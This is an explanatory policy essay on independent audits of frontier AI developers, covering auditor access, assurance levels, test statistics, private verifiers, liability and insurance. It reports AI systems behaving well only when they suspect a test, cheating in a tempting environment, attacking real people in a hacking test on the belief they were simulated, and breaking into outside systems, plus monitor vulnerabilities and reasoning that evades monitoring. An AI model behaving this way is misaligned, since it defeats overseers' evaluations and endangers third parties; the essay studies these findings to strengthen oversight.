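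An auditor can find serious flaws just by reading a developer's report. In May 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had cited a survey on how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and framing.

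Collecting records for an outsider can also turn up things the company did not know. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

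Testing makes sense only once the auditor knows where the company's own work looks weak. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether the results match, then adds tests that the company has not seen. The auditor must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers use.

Auditors test the safeguards separately. Skilled attackers try to get past the filters, and the auditor may switch the filters off to learn what the model would do if they failed. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks on such an exercise inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

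The auditor's report should state the scope, the evidence, the conclusion and which changes would make the conclusion out of date. The company may correct factual errors in a draft but should have no say over the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, the regulator.

Auditors can easily neglect to check whether a company has fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. To verify the fixes, an auditor would repeat the attacks that succeeded and then try variations, because a company can block the exact attack in a report and leave the underlying flaw in place.

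### What the auditor can see

An auditor who has only the public interface types requests and reads the answers, as a customer does. This can prove that a chatbot gives dangerous help, but it is a poor way to prove that the model can't give it. A filter may be hiding the ability, or the auditor may not have found the right way to ask. Brundage and colleagues therefore want even the lightest audits to give the auditor several versions of the model and the option of turning filters off.

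Access to the model's internals allows stronger tests. The auditor can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word and the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. With the weights, the auditor can also train the model a little further. If a model that seemed unable to write attack code can do it after a day of extra training, anyone who stole the weights could train it to do so too.

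Neither kind of access would reveal a model that the company hasn't disclosed. To find one, the auditor needs company records, especially of computing power. If a company's chips performed 10²⁷ operations in training last year and its declared models account for 6 × 10²⁶, the remaining 4 × 10²⁶ is enough for several models at the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, but the company should be able to show records of those runs.

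Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, since a thief could steal a model's weights through an auditor who can copy them. Auditors can work on the company's premises and computers, or divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used protected hardware to keep each side's secrets from the other. The trial has so far involved only small systems that are not in commercial use. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that can watch the tests can train its next model to pass them.

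### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has checked rather than taken on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface; some documents | No glaring problem turned up in this system | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
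| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internals; safety cases; logs; staff from several departments | In the areas sampled, the company ran its tests as reported and followed its release rules | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion |
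| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that the best current audits reached level 1 and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

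Level 1 is too weak for a compulsory certificate. The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act is supposed to check whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework, but a level 1 auditor relies on the company's own statements for much of that. A level 2 audit could determine whether the developer complied, and at $1 million it would cost 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

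Level 2 still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. That is reasonable for a company that invited the audit, but less so for an unwilling one that may lose a product launch if the audit goes badly. A compulsory scheme should therefore adopt parts of level 3 early, starting with accounts of the company's computing power and protection for employees who report a hidden model.

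### What a clean test result proves

If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Passing 3,000 tests is therefore still consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 1,000 uses. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or one in 630.

The tests also have to be independent. If the auditor produced the 3,000 tests by rewording 100 basic requests, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests would, and the limit rises to about one in 33. An average rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

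*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, explains why more testing cannot solve the problem for the most dangerous failures. It concerns programs whose failure could destroy an aircraft, for which a common target is less than one failure in a billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show that a program meets this target, which would take one computer about 342,000 years and 10,000 computers 34 years. They would have to start again after fixing any fault, because the repaired program is a different program.

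Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of reducing testing by combining several safeguards that each need less of it. Suppose a model wrongly helps one attacker in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will fail only once in a million attempts. But a request disguised as a scene from a novel might get past both. To show that the mistakes are unrelated, the auditor would have to run the same enormous test that combining safeguards was meant to avoid.

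AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run huge numbers of tests at once, so three billion chatbot tests are at least conceivable. But someone has to judge the answers, and a person who spent a minute on each would need 5,700 years. An AI judge that raised one false alarm per 10,000 answers would leave people 300,000 false alarms to check. The tests would also have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. To assess the risk of catastrophic failure, an auditor therefore has to rely heavily, as aviation regulators do, on evidence about how the company built the system and what safeguards contain it.

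Tests usually score a program on a single try at each case, which overstates its reliability even for everyday mistakes. Suppose a program that pays insurance claims decides 97 per cent of them correctly on a single try. If its mistakes are random, it will decide the same claim correctly five times in a row only 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵). An auditor should report the score for repeated tries, since a program that approves a claim on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday has made at least one mistake.

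### Models that suspect a test

Clean results are weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it has recognised a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test doesn't always change its behaviour, so the auditor needs to know how often it does. Anthropic has tried to measure this by looking at the model's internal activity. It judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for the slightly earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company published little or nothing about how awareness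 changed those choices, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the test results a little or ignore them.

Some evidence suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, the real rate would be almost five times the 7 per cent an auditor measured.

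Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. A correct description of the purpose and a false one moved the score substantially in opposite directions. Auditors therefore can't correct for test awareness by adjusting every score by a standard amount. They can run the same test with and without a hint about its purpose, publish both results, and compare them with records of the model's ordinary work.

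Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. In July 2026, during a hacking test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. This is sensible, because a model that is careless about whether a situation is real will sooner or later mistake a real one for a simulation.

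Auditors can learn some of this by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, but there may be less to read in future. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models in AISI's tests had managed only six-minute problems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had given a similar warning in May in *Loss of Oversight*, after interviewing 25 experts.

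### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows that an auditor with deep access can learn a lot, though the public may get to see little of it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's report listing what they saw, including measurements from each main stage of training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

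METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a sceptic relying only on the published evidence could still believe that little had changed.

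Much of the stronger evidence is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers, which is a fair concern that a safety regulator might share. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

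METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust. An earlier review had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but if a company did use such a veto, the public might never learn that a critical review existed.

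An audit report does not always need heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Research speed is probably harder to discuss openly, because the evidence for it overlaps with the trade secrets that make the research fast.

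The deep access helped in one respect, by showing the evaluators how close Anthropic's private estimate was to a twofold research speedup, which the public report did not reveal. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's confidential report gave a central estimate only slightly under two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

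The arrangement had weaknesses because it was voluntary. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

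A law could fix much of this by giving the regulator the complete report, letting the company redact only the public copy, and requiring an official who has read both versions to approve each redaction. It could also stop a company from cancelling an agreed check. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full METR report and backs a proposal to subpoena Anthropic, but regulators shouldn't need a subpoena to read an audit that the law required.

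### Auditors who stay

METR's eleven weeks were long for an AI audit, but a developer can start using a new model the week after the auditors leave. One answer is to keep auditors on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by stationing at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Federal rules give these inspectors the same access as regular employees and forbid the plant's staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. The commission also limits how many years an inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors don't grow too close to the people they are checking.

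Resident inspectors see a nuclear plant on ordinary days, when nobody has prepared for a visit, but they can still miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors were at the site.

Anthropic has begun something similar. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can also end this access, whereas a nuclear plant cannot remove its inspectors. Amodei's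 November proposal to put evaluators inside laboratories by law would remove that difference if the law gave them a right of access that the company could not withdraw. Anyone drafting such a rule, in Congress or for California's proposed Assure Act, should treat that right as the most important clause.

Keeping auditors on site continuously would help with two problems that a visiting auditor can hardly solve. Models that can detect artificial tests are less likely to detect a test task mixed in with their normal work, and a resident auditor could add such tasks or study records of the normal work instead. Resident auditors would also notice when staff started using a new model, without waiting for the FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries.

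The main danger is that resident auditors come to think like the company. They share its offices and secrets, and may want to work there, as the job offer to METR's team member suggests. Rotating auditors and barring them from taking a job with the company for a year or two afterwards would help. How auditors are chosen and paid also matters, for visiting auditors as well as residents. Cost should not be an obstacle. Twenty residents at each of five companies would be 100 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total per company would be $10 million, or 0.2 per cent of a $5 billion revenue. The harder task would probably be finding 100 people with the right skills who don't already work for an AI developer.

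## Private auditors: who chooses, pays and licenses them

American legislators who want outside checks on frontier AI have mostly given the work to private organisations, partly because of pay. The ordinary federal salary scale stops at about $200,000 a year, and a leading AI company may offer an experienced researcher several times as much. A private auditor can come closer to matching that offer. It can also change its methods faster. A federal agency must normally publish a draft, collect comments and answer them before it can alter a test written into a regulation, which takes months at best. A private auditor can drop a test as soon as it learns that a new model can detect it. Using several auditors with different methods may also catch faults that one auditor would miss.

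All of this helps only if the auditor wants to find faults, which depends largely on who hires and pays it.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known theory of private oversight for AI comes from *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which could be a customer of the private regulators they propose. They first published the idea in 2019. They argue that legislatures can't turn broad goals into technical requirements quickly enough, so governments leave the details to industry standards bodies, and private experts end up making choices about values that voters should control.

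They propose splitting the work between the government and private regulators. The government sets the required outcome, either as a number, such as how often a bank's system may approve fraudulent payments, or as a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome. Companies must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. That regulator writes the detailed rules, monitors the company and penalises violations. The government checks whether each regulator's customers are achieving the required outcome.

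Suppose the government allows banks one fraudulent approval per 10,000 payments. One private regulator checks payments by hand and charges $4 million a year. Another builds software that samples payments automatically, as Hadfield and Clark suggest, and charges $1 million for the same fraud rate. Banks would move to the cheaper regulator, and the public would lose nothing. A regulator that saved money by ignoring fraud would lose its licence when its customers' fraud rates rose.

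This kind of competition works only if the government can see the outcome. Banks usually discover fraud within weeks, but a lenient regulator of catastrophic AI risk might oversee five companies for ten years without an incident. Its record would look as good as a careful rival's, and its fees would be lower. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't work everywhere. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* describes a 2024 workshop where 33 experts looked for ways to put the idea into practice and identified several challenges.

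*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, favours compulsory checks for catastrophic risks and voluntary ones for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary checks more naturally than the compulsory ones.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act adapts this model for the largest developers. Its July text requires every very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation, or verifier, licensed by a new Commerce Department official. Developers must also hire a third party each year for a separate compliance audit.

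| | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing assessment by a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers only |
| Main question | Has the company substantially followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate against catastrophic risk? |
| Licence | None, but the auditor must show competence | Required |
| Rules on money | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result | Left to regulations on conflicts of interest and funding |
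| Who receives the report | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy within 30 days | The government and the developer at the same time |

Sending the verifier's report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good rule, because the developer can't press for changes to an unfavorable draft before the government reads it. Congress should apply the same rule to the compliance audit.

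An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit a plan describing the tests and methods it will use, how it will order corrections and check them, and how it will keep its methods up to date as models change. The plan must also name any subcontractors and give the staff's qualifications. Before granting a licence, the official must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe. No applicant could meet the second requirement if it were read literally, because no existing method can ensure such protection. In practice, the official will have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

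Overly strict licensing would also delay the duty to hire a verifier, which begins a year after the government first licenses one with room for a client. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the first verifier got its licence that October, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

The official must revoke a licence if the verifier's plan is materially misleading, if the verifier departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, or if the verifier loses its independence. Obsolete methods and breaches of the Act's other duties are also grounds for revocation. A verifier loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it proves that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make the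 repair.

That defence gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. It may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness, so that the report mentions whatever later goes wrong. The bill limits this a little, because each correction a verifier recommends creates more work for it. The developer must respond to each one within 14 days, and the verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.

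The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a shorter route for urgent dangers. A verifier must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary then considers an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, not when it first suspects a danger, so a verifier afraid of losing a client could delay by asking for one more test. Regulations should require verifiers to tell the government when they open an urgent inquiry, even if they later find nothing.

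Connecticut is trying a voluntary version of private certification. A law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't protect it completely. The pilot can't show how verifiers would treat an unwilling company, but the state could use it to compare two verifiers' verdicts on the same product.

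### When the audited company is the customer

Under most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. AI Frontiers argues that this gives verifiers a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. A lenient verifier might gain customers, because the people who would suffer from its leniency aren't the ones paying it.

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. A verifier with two clients, each paying $5 million a year, would lose half its income if one left after a harsh report. The July text doesn't set a minimum contract term, so the developer could hire a more lenient verifier for the next assessment. The developer couldn't hide the harsh report from the government, but other verifiers would see that the one that wrote it had lost a client.

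Supporters of private verification can reply that reputation matters too, because a verifier that approved a model shortly before a disaster might never find work again. But disasters are rare, and a satisfied client brings in income every year. A manager who expects to leave in three years may reasonably guess that nothing will go wrong before then. Some of the best evidence on whether reputation is enough comes from factories in India.

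### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has used private pollution auditors since 1996. An auditor measures a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and sends the regulator a yearly report. Until the experiment, every plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. As J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes, they randomly put 233 plants under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. (J-PAL is a research network that runs experiments on policies against poverty.)

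The researchers made four changes for the 233 plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. An independent technical agency repeated the measurements for a random 20 per cent of the audits. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

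The researchers also used the repeat visits, which followed the same procedures and used the same equipment as the audits, to measure the auditors' honesty. Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. For airborne dust and soot, they reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, when 59 per cent did. Some auditors apparently never took the readings.

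3ie found that false reports of compliance were 80 per cent less common under the new arrangement than at plants under the old system. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly in water pollutants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*. (A standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary between plants.) If emissions follow a bell curve, a cut of that size would bring an average plant down to a level that about 58 per cent of plants exceed. This modest improvement came only from changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, as the legal limits stayed the same.

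This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits, because the plants that got the new one were chosen at random. It doesn't show which of the four changes helped most, since all 233 plants received all four. Auditors who were randomly assigned to plants but not checked by repeat visits might have had no reason to lie, but also no reason to inspect the plants. Repeat visits might have caught false reports, but if plants had still chosen their own auditors, they might have kept looking for ones willing to take the risk.

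Applying the result to AI takes some care, because verifiers may honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Two teams using the same instrument on a chimney should get similar readings, so a large gap suggests dishonesty or carelessness. Tests of an AI model can be repeated in much the same way. A regulator should therefore re-check the parts of a report that have a right answer, such as test scores, and check whether the verifier interviewed the people it lists and read the logs it cites.

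### Breast implants and Enron

Europe's notified bodies, which certify products such as lifts, also work for the companies they assess. EU law gives them some independence from those companies. For example, a notified body may not tie its assessors' pay to the number of assessments they do or to the results.

Those rules didn't prevent fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. It announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often.

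The PIP case is better evidence about how auditors should inspect than about who should pay them, though critics often cite it as proof that companies shouldn't pay their own assessors. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and there is no sign that the inspectors knew and kept quiet to save the contract. An unannounced visit might have exposed the fraud. So might PIP's purchase records, which would have shown that it was buying far too little approved silicone for the implants it sold. Payment may still matter indirectly, because a notified body that makes surprise visits and searches its customers' accounts will probably lose some of them to a less intrusive competitor. A legal duty removes that disadvantage by requiring every notified body to make the same checks. In 2017 the EU required notified bodies to visit makers of medical devices unannounced at least once every five years.

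Arthur Andersen, which audited the American energy company Enron, is a clearer case of an auditor with something to lose. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and its staff shredded documents as Enron collapsed in late 2001. Yet Enron's fees were only about 0.5 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of over $9 billion. If so small a share can weaken an auditor's independence, a verifier that gets half its income from one developer is in a far more difficult position.

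Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The Act also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It did not change the most basic feature of the arrangement, which is that the audited company pays its auditor.

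In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for some part of its opinion. The inspectors choose difficult audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. The finding still suggests that two decades of inspection have not made careful auditing routine, although nobody would know the figure without the inspections.

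### Assignment, pooled fees, rotation and re-checks

Having the government assign verifiers is the most direct remedy, because developers then couldn't drop a verifier for being strict. With five very large developers and three verifiers, the government could assign them by lot every three years. The July bill lets developers choose. Any revision, including the one Trahan summarised in November, should be judged partly on whether it takes that choice away.

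Developers have two fair complaints about being assigned a verifier by lottery. First, the lottery might match a company working mainly on biology with a verifier that specialises in hacking. The government could avoid this by drawing only from verifiers qualified to assess the company's main risks. Second, a developer might have to reveal its most valuable secrets to an organisation it has good reason to distrust, for instance because the lead assessor used to work for a rival. A developer should be able to object to a specific conflict of interest, but not to request a different verifier without one.

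Assignment also weakens competition, which was one of the reasons for using private verifiers. If the work is assigned at random, a verifier wins no extra work by improving its methods. The government could restore that incentive by giving more assignments to verifiers whose findings are most often confirmed by repeat audits. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the regulator rather than the developer.

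Central payment works well when verifiers are assigned to developers. For example, five developers might each pay $10 million a year into a fund that pays verifiers fixed fees. According to Fathom, Anthropic's proposal includes pooled funding and protection against shopping for lenient evaluators. OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditors, which Fathom considers the weakest version. A pool is not enough if developers still choose their verifiers, because each verifier's share of the money would depend on pleasing developers. Fixed fees could also encourage verifiers to do less work, since they earn the same for two weeks as for two months.

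Re-checks deal with that danger, and the FRONTIER Act already lets the government order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But it doesn't have to, and a busy agency might not, so the law should set a minimum. If five developers each had two reports a year, re-checking 20 per cent of them, as in Gujarat, would mean two re-checks a year, which seems affordable.

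How well re-checks deter cheating depends on the penalty as well as the frequency. Let *g* be what a verifier gains from a false report, *q* the chance of a re-check and *L* what it loses if caught. If a re-check always exposes the falsehood, a verifier that cares only about money will cheat when *g* is greater than *qL*. When *g* is a $5 million contract, *q* is 20 per cent and *L* is a licence worth $20 million, the expected loss is $4 million, so cheating is profitable. Raising *q* to 30 per cent makes the expected loss $6 million, which is enough to deter the verifier. Assignment lowers *g* instead, perhaps to almost nothing, which is why the Gujarat reforms probably worked better together than any of them would have alone.

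Rotating auditors limits the friendships that grow over years of working together. EU rules generally allow a lead auditor of medical devices no more than three years in a row with the same manufacturer. Rotation is harder in AI, because a new team may need months to learn how a company trains and protects its models. Replacing the lead assessor every three years and the auditing organisation every six would be a reasonable compromise. It would also give each verifier some reason to be careful, since a competitor would eventually review its old files.

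Rotation and assignment both need several verifiers, and there may be too few. The FRONTIER Act calls for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers hold licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. If the first report showed only one verifier, drawing lots would be pointless, and the government would need to do more of the checking itself.

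### Making auditors liable

If victims could sue careless auditors, a verifier would have a reason to be careful even when its client pays well. The FRONTIER Act instead makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. People who lose only property therefore can't sue the verifier, and those who can sue must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

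Immunity has a practical purpose, since a verifier with 40 employees couldn't pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the prospect of a lawsuit on that scale might discourage anyone competent from applying. But total immunity goes further than it needs to. Congress could make verifiers liable for gross negligence up to, say, ten times their yearly fee from that developer. A verifier earning $5 million would then risk $50 million, a serious loss but one it might be able to insure against. EU law requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance in most cases.

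The other penalty is revoking a verifier's licence, but a government with only two verifiers will hesitate to close one. Fines and temporary bans on new work would be easier to impose.

### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers prefers to require developers to carry liability insurance and have the insurer assess the risk. An insurer has more of its own money at stake than an auditor does. Under the July bill, a verifier paid $5 million a year that approves a dangerous model can lose only its licence and future fees, while an insurer that has sold the developer $10 billion of cover could have to pay out all of it.

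Insurers can also reward caution with lower premiums. An insurer that estimated a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of paying out the full $10 billion would need to charge at least $50 million a year to cover the expected loss. If better containment halved that chance, the insurer could lower the premium by $25 million a year, which would give a developer good reason to spend $10 million a year on the containment.

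The case for insurers rests partly on history. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers encouraged brick buildings in eighteenth-century Philadelphia and how property insurers paid for early standards for electrical equipment. Once American law made employers responsible for injuries at work, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machines surely helped too. Trout works for a company that insures AI risk, but did the research before taking the job.

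Nuclear power is closer to AI, because insurers had to price rare disasters with hardly any data. Trout reports that in the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study estimated one per 20,000 years. With 70 reactors running, that meant an incident about every six years by the insurers' estimate and every 286 years by the government's. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right. But nuclear insurers work alongside government inspectors, so their success doesn't show that insurance can replace public oversight.

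Insurance can also make companies less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout accepts this but argues that insurance still reduces harm when companies were taking too little care to begin with. Frontier developers probably are, because they are in a race and a large enough disaster would bankrupt them before they had paid for all of it. The argument is plausible if the insurer watches its customers closely, but weaker if it sets premiums by company size alone, since a careful developer would then pay as much as a reckless one of the same size.

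Some insurers find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than to reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout recommends disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault for catastrophes, which would leave the lawyers less to dispute. Some opt-in schemes would instead protect certified developers from lawsuits, but insurers have little reason to prevent harm that nobody can sue over.

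Developers may not be able to buy the insurance. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, and OpenAI and Anthropic already can't get enough cover, even for harms far smaller than the ones experts fear. Terrorism insurance became scarce in a similar way after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, some large construction projects halted because lenders required such cover, and the government had to step in. A law that required $10 billion of AI cover tomorrow might amount to an accidental ban on frontier AI, or fail because regulators exempted everyone.

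Large companies can get around the shortage by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Google and Microsoft already have such subsidiaries. A developer could use one to satisfy a badly written mandate without any outsider examining its models, so the law would have to require an independent insurer.

Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If five developers insured one another, each would have to help pay for the others' disasters, and so would want them to be careful. No single member would control the board. Members might still agree on weak standards that suited all five, so a mutual would need some directors from outside the industry. If developers refused to form one, the government could make existing insurers share the risk through a joint company, as they do for some nuclear risks.

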